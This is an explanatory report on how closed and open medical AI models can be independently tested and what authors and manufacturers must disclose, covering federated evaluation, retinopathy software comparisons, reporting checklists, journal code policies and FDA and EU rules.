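Judging by the scores, the complaint that open models perform worse is partly true. A clinic that wants the best available answer to a hard written question has reason to choose a closed model. In a published study, an 87% from an open-weight model that readers can check may be worth more than a 95% that nobody can repeat in two years. On chest X-rays the scores are close, so little performance is lost by choosing an open model.

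Cost is a stronger objection to the largest models. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so a hospital would need at least eleven graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run it. Tarabanis and colleagues warn that this could push smaller and rural hospitals towards commercial products or partnerships with richer hospitals. Hospitals also have to install and maintain an open model themselves, and Gaige reports that closed models have been easier to connect to patient-record software.

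Smaller models avoid most of the expense. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the larger MedGemma 2 has 25.2 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token. The weights still take up about 50 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the model runs much faster than an ordinary one of that size. Google designed it for hospital servers. Letting a small model search a library also helps. In the cardiology test, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from about 25% to 57.5%, still far below the human average of 78%.

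Once weights are public, their owner has little control over them. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans dangerous, illegal and malicious uses, and Google reserves a right in the licence to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". But it has no obvious way to restrict a copy on an offline computer. The rules will deter hospitals and companies, which can be sued, more than an anonymous seller of fake medical advice. A model like MedGemma probably adds little danger, since such a seller can already download general models that do better on medical exams. That argument would be weaker for an open model that outperformed everything else available.

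Even when a model's weights are public, its answers can vary from run to run unless users accept a slower server. Training the model again on the same data makes a larger difference. When the EPFL team repeated its training of Apertus-70B, the MedQA score was 69.6% instead of 71.1%, or about 19 questions lower. A group that repeated the training exactly could therefore miss the published score by more than a point, so researchers who want others to reproduce an exact result have to release the trained weights along with the data and code.

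## Can a closed model be tested independently without being released?

The owner of a closed model can let outsiders test it without releasing it. Companies have already let outsiders run their face recognition and eye-screening software on images the companies had never seen. Direct tests like these are needed because testing an open model cannot show whether a closed model's published score was right. The possible arrangements differ in who runs the model, who holds the test data and who decides whether to publish the result.

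| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who holds the test data | Who gets the results | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing, as for face recognition | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Federated evaluation | Each hospital, on its own computers | Each hospital | The hospital, then the test's organisers and the model's owner | The organisers, once the hospital approves |
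| Side-by-side comparison | The researchers | The researchers' hospital | The researchers | The researchers, on terms agreed with the companies |
| Commercial testing service | A secure platform | Partner hospitals | The developer | The developer |
| Legal protection for testers | The owner | The tester | The tester | The tester |

### A public agency with a secret test set

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, has tested companies' face and speaker recognition software since the 1990s. For face recognition, a developer sends NIST a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. The developer keeps its source code and training data private. In 2019, NIST also published a report on how the errors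 differ between groups of people.

In April 2026, Karpurapu and colleagues, who had been unable to come close to Apple's accuracy in estimating age from the pulse, proposed the same kind of test for health data. NIST, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or an independent consortium could run it. The testers would start with common, deadly diseases that doctors can catch early from easily collected data, such as heart rhythm recordings and mammograms, and would report results overall and for each demographic group.

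Under this scheme, Apple could submit its age model and keep the weights private. But the testers would need wrist recordings from many people of known age, and the public wearable-device datasets that Karpurapu and colleagues list cover about 50 people at most. Apple would also have to agree, since the proposal includes no way to compel a company. Face recognition companies probably take part because governments buy their products and look at the rankings. A regulator or a large hospital group could apply similar pressure by asking for a test result before it approves or buys a product.

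A company could submit a better version than the one it sells. To prevent this, the testers could publish a hash of the software, a short code calculated from the file that changes whenever the file does. A hospital could then check that its copy matches, provided the product runs on the hospital's own computers.

Karpurapu and colleagues also warn that a fixed test set goes out of date as medical practice changes, and that developers start to fit their models to it. Developers can do this even if nobody leaks the cases. Suppose a company submits ten versions of a model to a secret test of 1,000 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the ten scores would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the company could advertise 82%.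 Versions of one model usually share many mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. Testers can limit the problem by restricting the number of submissions and publishing every score.

### Sending the model to the hospitals

In federated evaluation, the model travels to the hospitals, the patient data stays there and only the scores leave. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe a platform for this, designed by the non-profit consortium MLCommons. A test has five steps:

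1. A committee, which may include doctors, researchers and regulators, defines the task, the rules for labelling cases and the way to calculate scores.
2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own data, using a program that the committee supplies.
3. The model's owner packages the model in a container, a file that holds everything the software needs to run.
4. Each hospital downloads the container, checks that it is safe and runs it locally. The run needs no internet connection.
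5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them. The committee controls access to the combined results.

The largest trial was a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which 32 hospitals on six continents ran 41 models. Two of the four smaller pilots, on brain tumours and the pancreas, used public datasets in place of hospitals. The third used private videos to test whether models could recognise the stages of an operation, and the fourth tested the platform on cloud servers. Participants complained about thin documentation and poor error messages, and the organisers had to check by hand whether each model suited each dataset.

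These trials show that many hospitals can run the same models without sharing patient data, but not that a company would send a valuable closed model to 32 hospitals, because the competition used open models that its organisers kept in a shared place. Anyone with the container may be able to extract the weights. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest encryption, secure hardware and contract terms that forbid reverse engineering. In 2023 they were still developing protections for models.

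Uploading only summary scores also limits what outsiders can check. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 cases at one hospital and 10 of 20 at another. The average of the two sensitivities is 70%, but the model caught 100 of 120 cases, or 83%. If the hospitals upload only percentages, outsiders can't calculate the 83%. They also can't calculate the AUC for all the patients together, because that requires comparing the scores of patients at different hospitals. A committee should therefore ask for counts, and for individual patients' scores where privacy rules allow it.

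Bad results could also go unpublished. A hospital can decline to upload its scores, and the committee may let the model's owner decide whether to publish them. More than 20 companies contributed to MedPerf, so a committee could include people with a stake in the outcome. The best safeguard is for the committee to commit, before anyone runs a model, to publishing every result.

### Comparing several products under contract

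Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes, and several companies sell software that decides from the photographs who needs to see a specialist. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested such products on photographs of American veterans' eyes.

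The researchers invited 23 companies, including Google and Microsoft, but only five took part, submitting seven systems in total. Each company sent a workstation with a locked version of its software. The researchers ran the software offline, so the companies never received the photographs, and they securely erased the workstations afterwards. The article names the five companies but calls the systems A to G, because the researchers had agreed not to reveal which results belonged to which company.

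Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran a larger comparison in north-east London and named each company in the published results (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). Lee was also on that team.

| | American veterans, 2021 | London, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies invited | 23 | 25 |
| Companies that took part | 5, with seven systems | 8, with eight systems |
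| Screening visits | 34,901 | 202,886 |
| Results published by name | No | Yes |
| What counted as a case | Any retinopathy, or an unreadable image | Retinopathy serious enough for referral |
| Sensitivity | 51.0% to 85.9% | 83.7% to 98.7% |

The two ranges of sensitivity are not comparable, because the veterans' programme counted even mild disease as a case. Many products aim to detect moderate or worse disease, which may explain some of the low American figures.

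In the worst result, system A missed 25.58% of the patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, among 735 American visits that experts regraded. The programme's human graders missed none. The reported P-value of 0.000977 implies that system A missed 11 of 43 patients. The test gives that value when the software and the graders disagree on 11 patients and the graders are right every time (2 × 0.5¹¹), and 11 is 25.58% of 43. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 40%, so the failure is serious even at the lower end. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were in use in clinics, but their identities were masked, so a clinic using one of these companies' products cannot tell whether it has system A.

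The London results are more useful to a buyer. NEC's system caught 98.7% of the patients who needed referral but flagged 69.5% of those who did not. MONA's caught 84.2% and flagged only 13.5%. All eight systems caught at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. A programme could therefore choose between a product that misses very few patients and one that saves its staff more work.

Lee and colleagues withheld company names from their results to encourage companies to take part, but a slightly larger share accepted in London, where the researchers published names. One likely reason is that the London team was testing products for possible use in England's national screening programme, which is a very large customer. Still, 17 companies stayed out of the London study. Google was invited to both studies and joined neither. AirDoc and Retina-AI Health took part in the American study but not the London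 one. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have feared poor results. If so, the published results are better than those of the market as a whole.

The work involved may also have deterred some companies. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the London team set up a secure server inside the hospital trust. Each company signed a non-disclosure agreement, received 6,268 practice images from older visits and packaged its software to run offline. The researchers signed an agreement covering the software if a company asked for one. Both sides then ran the software on the practice images and compared outputs to confirm that the hospital's copy worked as it did at the company. After this check, the researchers ran the real test without giving the companies the test images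 or the human grades. Getting from the invitation to a working copy took between 96 and 460 days.

The companies had all supplied working copies by about the end of August 2023, but the results came out in late 2025. Such delays mean that buyers read about old software. The published list gives a version number for only three of the eight systems, so a clinic can't easily tell whether it has the version the researchers tested.

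Public bodies and charities paid for the London study, and the researchers report no commercial interest in any of the systems. The screening programme stores its images in software made by NEC, one of the competitors, but Rudnicka and colleagues say that nobody had used the programme's images to develop any of the systems. Some other comparisons have closer industry ties. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested 21 systems on 156 patients, using a handheld camera made by one author's employer.

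### Assurance laboratories in the United States

At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals, technology companies and others, proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. CHAI said the laboratories would evaluate models before, during and after their introduction in hospitals, and would not be part of any government regulatory process. It planned about 30 laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI dropped the network in early 2025.

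The nearest thing to a working laboratory opened a few months later. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes a service run by the company BeeKeeperAI, with patient data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. A developer submits a model for heart failure, and the platform runs it on the patient data in a secure environment, so neither side has to hand its property to the other. This solves the technical problem that MedPerf left open, but the business arrangements are less reassuring:

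- The developer pays for the test.
- The developer decides whether and when to publish the result, so buyers may see only the good ones.
- Mount Sinai, which supplies some of the data, is also an investor in BeeKeeperAI.
- The service cannot test a model on a particular hospital's own patients.

When the service opened, it had no models to test and none on the way. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive said that another validation "could create waves" for a start-up that had already begun selling its product. This risk gives buyers a good reason to want the test, but it also explains why few developers would pay for one.

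CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI gave up the network because hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they had already installed than about testing tools before buying them. One large hospital system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. The plan had also met political opposition. In 2024 Republican lawmakers and some investors objected to the role of large technology companies in CHAI. In October 2025, after CHAI had dropped the network, two senior health officials in the Trump administration wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

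In place of the laboratories, CHAI turned to companies that help hospitals manage their AI tools. CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* lists several as certified, but one of the companies says CHAI asked them in February 2026 to stop calling themselves that. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports that in July CHAI launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI.

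Other organisations have taken up parts of the idea:

- The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are building a smaller laboratory for models that predict heart disease.
- The US National Institutes of Health (2026) recommended a laboratory that would give researchers benchmarks, testing methods and guides. It would mainly help people build AI well rather than check companies' products.
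- ECRI, a non-profit organisation, is looking for hospitals to help it design a way of evaluating AI devices after installation. It says it will work with the FDA, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).
- Several states are setting up "sandboxes", which are supervised programmes for trying out healthcare AI, while federal regulation stalls. In December, Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reported Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work.

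None of these is a national laboratory that tests products and publishes the results whether or not the maker likes them.

### Legal protection for testers

Outsiders can also test a closed model through its public website or API without the company's invitation, but the company may close their accounts or sue them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of policies at seven leading generative AI developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Some terms of service prohibited safety research, and companies had suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws.

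The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Software companies commonly make such promises to security researchers, and the US Department of Justice gives those researchers some protection too. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection for AI testing.

A safe harbour would also help doctors, although the review was not about medicine. Suppose a psychiatrist wants to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers to suicidal patients. The test requires sending hundreds of messages that look like those of someone planning an overdose, and the company might close the account as a result. A safe harbour would protect the account, so the psychiatrist could finish the test and publish the chatbot's answers.

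A safe harbour requires little of the company, and it is the only arrangement here that lets outsiders choose what to test without first negotiating with the company. But it does not give testers a fixed version of the model, information about its training data or the right to keep using it after the company retires it. The protection also depends on the company's definition of good faith, unless a law sets one. And it does not stop a company from attacking the findings, as OpenEvidence did when it demanded the retraction of the NYU team's comparison.

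### Has anyone tested a general-purpose language model this way?

No general-purpose language model appears to have gone through an independent medical test under any of the first four arrangements in the table. The retinopathy studies covered narrow image classifiers. The arrangement described by Karpurapu and colleagues is still only a proposal. MedPerf's developers wrote in 2023 that the platform could support models such as GPT-4, but described this as future work. In the published medical tests of closed language models, testers sent queries to the owner's servers.

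Size is one obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, compared with 6 to 90 for the London team's software packages, though a university computing centre could still manage it. The harder problem is that the owner would have to let the model's weights leave its servers. MedPerf's plan avoids this by sending the hospital a small program that passes each case to the owner's API. But the patient data then leaves the hospital, which removes the main advantage of federated evaluation, and the hospital would need a contract and a service that meets privacy law.

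Testing a language model through an API also makes it harder to keep the test cases secret, because the model's owner receives every question. An eye-screening system can instead be tested on an offline workstation, where its owner never sees the photographs. Unless a contract forbids the language model's owner from training on the questions, the test set is fully secret only the first time someone uses it. A platform like BeeKeeperAI's could in principle keep the questions from the owner, if it had enough computing power and the owner trusted it with the model's weights.

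Hidden questions test a model on material it has had no chance to memorise, which public benchmarks cannot guarantee. Testers can also compare results on hidden and public questions of similar difficulty. If a model scores 95% on the public ones and 80% on the hidden ones, data contamination is a likely reason.

The drawback of a hidden test is that readers cannot check the questions or the answer key. In the American retinopathy study, Lee and colleagues had experts regrade the 735 visits and found that the veterans' programme's original grades had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. A test that relied on those grades would have marked many correct answers wrong. Whoever runs a hidden test can also have experts check the key, and can publish each batch of questions once newer ones replace it, so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

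## What are authors and manufacturers asked to disclose?

Independent tests of closed medical models are still rare, so readers and hospitals depend mostly on what authors and manufacturers disclose. Researchers who publish a study are expected to follow checklists and journal rules. Companies that sell a product must follow medical device law, but much of what they tell regulators is not made public.

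### What the checklists require of authors

A reporting checklist sets out the facts an article should contain so that readers can judge the study. The TRIPOD checklists, which began in 2015, cover models that diagnose or predict illness. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended them to language models. Of its 50 requirements, 32 apply to every study and the rest only to certain kinds, such as studies that build a new model.

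MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower but more detailed. Its first version, from 2024, was mainly for researchers who typed questions into a chatbot's website. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) added items for APIs and for models that researchers run themselves.

| What authors should report | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and last date of training | Name, version (ideally the exact snapshot), developer, and whether it is closed |
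| Date of the queries | Yes, for closed models | Yes, for closed models |
| Instructions given to the model | How the authors wrote and chose them | The same, plus the exact text, ready to copy |
| Settings | Temperature, output length and similar | Temperature and similar |
| Repeated runs | Consistency of the answers | Number of runs, how the authors combined them and how well they agreed |
| Overlap between test and training data | Dates of the oldest and newest text in each | Any overlap, and the web address of test data taken from the internet |

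The exact text of the instructions matters because small changes can alter the answers. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study of LI-RADS, a scale for how likely a liver lesion is to be cancer. Asking a model to "calculate" the category produced substantially different output from asking it to "determine" the category. Park and colleagues also prefer an API to a chatbot's website for standalone questions, because a chatbot's answer depends on what came earlier in the conversation. They recommend stating whether the people who wrote the instructions had seen the test cases, because someone who has seen them can fit the wording to them without copying any data.

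A study of a closed model such as GPT-4 can satisfy every item on both checklists, even though no reader can run the model. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors who use an existing model can cite whatever its developer has published or state that the information is not available. The checklist has items on the availability of the study's data and code, but none on whether anyone else can run the model. MI-CLEAR-LLM encourages authors to share the model "if feasible", but users of a closed model can never do so. Gallifant and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for appraising a study's quality.

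The imaging checklists address access more directly. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, includes an item on whether the software, trained model and data are available. STARD-AI, published in 2025 for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers public access to data and code and whether others can audit the system's outputs. Under both checklists, "not available" is an acceptable answer. Park and Suh reviewed the 2024 updates in *Reporting Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Studies in Healthcare* and found important issues still unaddressed, so they added their own recommendations for language models. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) describes a newer checklist from an international group. It covers foundation models and language models, including those that read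 images.

### How much do studies actually report?

*Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checks 159 studies against the original MI-CLEAR-LLM. The studies appeared between November 2022 and June 2024 in journals from the top tenth of their specialties, so their reporting should be among the best. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) similarly examines 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024 in journals of any rank.

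| Reported in the article | 159 studies in leading journals | 246 radiology studies |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | 100% | 100% |
| Version | 96.9% | 27.6% (exact version) |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Full instructions | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Handling of random variation | 15.1% | 22.8% gave the number of runs, 16.7% settings such as temperature |
| Whether test data overlapped with training data or with data used to refine the instructions | 13.2% | Not measured |

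The gap in the version row is too wide for journal quality alone to explain. Ko and colleagues probably counted a label such as "GPT-4" as a version, while Suh and colleagues looked for the exact version. If so, the 27.6% is more useful for anyone hoping to repeat a study, because a label like "GPT-4" covers several snapshots.

The MI-CLEAR-LLM items break down into 14 details. The median study in leading journals reported six of them, and no study reported more than 11. Only 6.3% of studies stated whether the model could search the web, although web access can change accuracy substantially. Of the 76 studies that took test questions from the internet, 43 gave the web addresses.

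These numbers don't show that authors ignored the checklists. MI-CLEAR-LLM came out in September 2024, after every study in Ko and colleagues' sample, so their "adherence" figures describe what researchers did before the checklist existed. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies published before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share giving full instructions fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, while the share giving only examples rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. No other change was statistically significant. But the later group ends five months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, and many of its authors must have submitted their articles before then, so the comparison came too early to test whether checklists work.

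Two later, small reviews found gaps in disclosure. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None published the model's instructions in full, three published none of them, and one referred to TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most explained their background and aims well, but they often omitted details of the model and its instructions and seldom shared code.

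### Worked example: "we used GPT-4"

Suppose a hospital team in 2024 tested whether a language model could find pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in discharge notes. Its methods section reads: "We used GPT-4 to classify 300 notes." A reader cannot tell whether the team used the ChatGPT website or the API, which snapshot of the model it used, or whether it also used the 300 notes to refine its instructions to the model. A version that meets the checklists might read as follows, with invented numbers:

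> We used GPT-4 (OpenAI, a closed model), snapshot gpt-4-0613, through OpenAI's API from 4 to 8 March 2024. OpenAI says the model's training data ends in September 2021. Doctors at our hospital wrote the 300 unpublished test notes in 2023. One researcher, who had not seen the test notes, refined the instructions on 40 other notes and stopped after six versions. Supplement 1 contains all six, with the final text exactly as we sent it. We sent each note as a separate request, without a system prompt or earlier messages, at temperature 0, with a limit of 10 tokens and all other settings at their defaults. We ran each note five times and used the majority answer. All five runs agreed on 279 notes (93%). Two physicians independently decided the correct answer for each note without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on 288 (96%), and a third physician settled the other 12. The majority answer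 was correct for 252 notes (84%), and single runs ranged from 83% to 85%. Supplement 2 contains our program, all 1,500 timestamped answers, and the correct answer for each note. The notes are private, but researchers can apply to our data committee for access.

A full TRIPOD-LLM report would also cover funding, ethical approval, the patients' characteristics and the computing power used, but those belong in other parts of the article. The rewrite is about 200 words long, so lack of space is a weak reason to omit the details it contains, especially as most journals accept supplements.

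The details about notes and dates show that contamination is unlikely, because the doctors wrote the notes after the model's training data ended. The five runs show that random variation moved the score by about a point. Supplement 2 is probably the most valuable addition. It contains only yes-or-no answers and no patient text, so the hospital could publish it, and anyone could recalculate the 84% without GPT-4 or the notes.

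### What stays uncheckable after full reporting

Several things about this study would remain out of an outsider's reach, however carefully the team filled in the checklist:

- **Whether GPT-4 gives these answers.** OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 in October 2026, so nobody can send it the notes again. Complete reporting does nothing about retirement, which Wolfrath and colleagues found within two years of publication for about four in ten uses of a model.
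- **What else was running.** OpenAI could have changed the snapshot or filtered some requests during those five days. Authors can disclose hidden features only when they know about them, and MI-CLEAR-LLM requires no more than that.
- **What the model trained on.** The September 2021 date is the company's word. Here the notes were private, which gives some protection. A team that used public exam questions could only report that it did not know whether GPT-4 had seen them.
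- **Why it got 48 notes wrong.** The team can describe the wrong answers, but explaining them would take access to the model's weights at least.
- **Whether the account is true.** A reader has no way to confirm that the 1,500 answers came from GPT-4, or that the team did not try four other models and report the best. Wu and colleagues make the general point that authors can enter faulty information in a checklist and that filling it in does not validate the method.

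The last problem exists in all research, but a closed model makes it worse. If the team had used an open-weight model at temperature 0 on a server set up to give the same answer to the same input each time, a second group with access to the notes could have rerun the program and compared the answers line by line.

### Do journals refuse results that no reviewer can run?

Journals could go further than the checklists by rejecting studies of closed models. None of the rules below makes rejection automatic, and the strictest ones have exceptions.

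**Nature Portfolio** publishes *Nature*, *Nature Medicine* and many other journals. Its *Reporting standards and availability of data, materials, code and protocols* requires authors to make their data, code and protocols promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications" and to disclose any restrictions to the editors. The parent company's *Our Code Policy* entitles reviewers to request code, and the Nature journals require authors to submit it for review. According to Manusights' *Nature data availability statement*, a guide based on the rules as they stood in October 2026, authors whose conclusions depend on custom code must state in the published article whether and how others can get it, which can include saying that they can't.

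In practice the exceptions are large. *Nature Medicine* published both TRIPOD-LLM and the Med-PaLM 2 article in 2025, and Google released neither the code nor the weights of Med-PaLM 2. In the best-documented exception, from biology, *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind. One of the reviewers, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists protested in a letter to the journal. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that journals should work with private companies, many of whose results never reach peer review.

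DeepMind at first let people use AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, to protect commercial interests such as drug discovery at a sister company. After the protest, it promised to release the code within six months, and it did. Only academic scientists could get the weights, and only on request, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes *Nature*'s news report. So scientists got more from DeepMind by protesting publicly after publication than the reviewer got by asking for the code beforehand, when the journal could still have refused the article.

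***Patterns***, a data science journal, comes closest to refusing studies that depend on closed models. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), *On the transparency of large AI models*, its editors reserve the right to decline articles on tools or methods that rely "solely or mainly" on such models. They encourage authors who use a closed model to repeat the key parts of the study on an open one, and advise those who work with a company to arrange early for reviewers to see the model, code and data. But they write that they cannot ban commercial models, given how much these affect society, and do not want to. For important topics they look for a compromise. Their example is a study that had to test closed products to show that programs meant to detect AI-written text were biased against people who are not native English speakers. The editors describe their policy as suggestions, "not hard rules".

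*JAMA Network Open*, a general medical journal, receives dozens of articles a month on clinical uses of language models. Mass General's *JAMA Network Open Publishes Criteria for Manuscripts Reporting Clinical Use of AI* summarises what the editors want, including replication, tests of alternative instructions and an investigation of wrong answers. They discourage articles that merely compare versions of a model, because these rarely interest non-specialists. The criteria improve how authors use a closed model but still let them choose which model to use.

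The *Korean Journal of Radiology* published the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, whose lead author is the journal's editor-in-chief. The checklist treats a closed model as a normal choice that authors should identify, date and explain.

A journal has more power to require access to a closed model when the model's developer wrote the article. If Google submits an article about its own model, the editors can make reviewer access a condition of publication, and Google can comply or publish elsewhere. A hospital team that submits an article about GPT-4 does not have the model to share, but the editors can ask for the model's answers or ask the team to repeat the study with an open-weight model. Lenient rules are therefore easier to defend for the hospital team than for Google.

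Stricter rules seem to lead authors to share more. Wu and colleagues found links to code in less than 20% of the medical journal articles they searched. Articles at specialist conferences on machine learning in healthcare shared code much more often, and of the three conferences they examined, the two where articles shared it most often may have had stricter requirements. The rules probably don't explain the whole difference, because authors at these conferences probably also come from fields where sharing is normal.

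### What manufacturers tell the US Food and Drug Administration

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The full application, which contains the test reports and software documentation, is confidential. The company usually writes a public summary of several pages that describes the product, its intended use and the older product it resembles, and often gives a few test results. The FDA publishes a longer review for new kinds of device and for the riskiest ones. It also keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised.

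In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients and consider publishing a model card, which briefly describes a model, its tests and its limits in a standard format. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, so a company may leave the model card out.

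Under final FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make to its AI, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Wu and colleagues note that these plans require the manufacturer to demonstrate reproducible performance. The manufacturer does this for the FDA, using its own tests. A hospital learns from the product's labelling that the software may change, and it has to check for itself whether an update made the tool worse for its patients.

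*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) measured how much reaches the public. The researchers read the FDA's published documents for 692 AI devices authorised up to 2023:

| Information in the public documents | Share of 692 devices |
|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance tests | 46.1% |
| Age of the people in the tests | 18.4% |
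| Race or ethnicity of the people in the tests | 3.6% |
| A link to a scientific article on safety and effectiveness | 1.9% |

These figures describe only the summaries. The confidential applications may contain much more, and an FDA reviewer may have seen results by age and race for many of these products. But a hospital that serves mostly older patients could not tell from the summary whether the tests included any older patients. Journal articles do not always supply the missing information, because Antonissen and colleagues found no articles for a third of the radiology products certified in Europe.

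Some software never goes through this process. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support a clinician's decision from the definition of a medical device, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. An excluded tool has no application and no public summary. Language models that answer doctors' questions and cite their sources are obvious candidates, though whether a given product qualifies depends on what it does.

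### The rule for health-record software

A different US rule covers predictive tools inside patient-record software, such as sepsis alarms. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies this software, and hospitals have strong financial reasons to buy certified products. The department issued the rule, known as HTI-1, around the turn of 2024. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of certified software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose and inputs, the patients in its training data, how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness, and how often it will be updated.

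If the rule had existed when Epic released its first sepsis alarm, a hospital could have looked up whether anyone had tested it on outside patients. But the rule does not require external validation, and a developer may report that none is available. Developers have to give these details only to the software's users, while the public gets a summary of how the developer manages the risks of its tools. A researcher therefore cannot compare two companies' alarms without a customer's help.

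In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a larger plan to cut the burden of certification. Hospitals would then have to obtain the same facts by contract, which a large hospital group could insist on but a small rural hospital probably could not. Disclosure rules in general are vulnerable because a new administration can withdraw them, and each hospital or patient gains only a little from keeping them.

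### What European law adds

In the European Union, government-authorised companies called notified bodies inspect a medical device's technical file before the device can go on sale. The file is confidential, and manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Software that reads X-rays usually falls into a lower class, so the public may see no test results.

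The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Providers will have to document their training data and tests, and give hospitals instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. Authorities will be able to demand the documentation and, in some circumstances, the source code. These rules do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted sets August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The Act also creates a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but does not require registration of systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

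The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the closed base models under many medical tools, started earlier. Since August 2025, companies that release a new model in the EU have had to publish a summary of what they trained it on. For models already on sale by then, they have until August 2027. The summary covers broad categories and major sources, so a researcher could learn from it that a model was trained on a large crawl of the web, but not whether the training data included a particular set of exam questions.

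| Rule | What the public sees | What customers see | What stays with the regulator or inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | A short summary | Labelling and instructions | The full application |
| US health-record rule | A summary of risk management | Facts about each tool's data and tests | Evidence for certification |
| EU medical device law | Clinical summaries for implants and the riskiest devices only | Instructions for use | The technical file |
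| EU AI Act, base models | A summary of the training data | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Fuller documentation, on request |

None of these rules gives an outside researcher the right to run the product, obtain a version of it that will not change, or see the results for individual test cases.

### Is disclosure a substitute for access?

Critics of disclosure can point to Epic's first sepsis alarm. Customers could see its formula and inputs, and the AUC on the information sheet was correct under Epic's own definition of sepsis. The Michigan researchers found the much lower AUC of 0.63 only by testing the alarm's stored scores against a different definition. A more detailed sheet might have revealed that Epic used billing codes in its definition, which might have worried a careful reader, but nobody could have calculated the 0.63 from it.

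Disclosure can also falsely reassure readers. A hospital committee may treat a completed form with 31 answers as evidence that the tool works, although the developer wrote every answer. The checklists can mislead reviewers in the same way, because a study can satisfy every item even if its model has been withdrawn.

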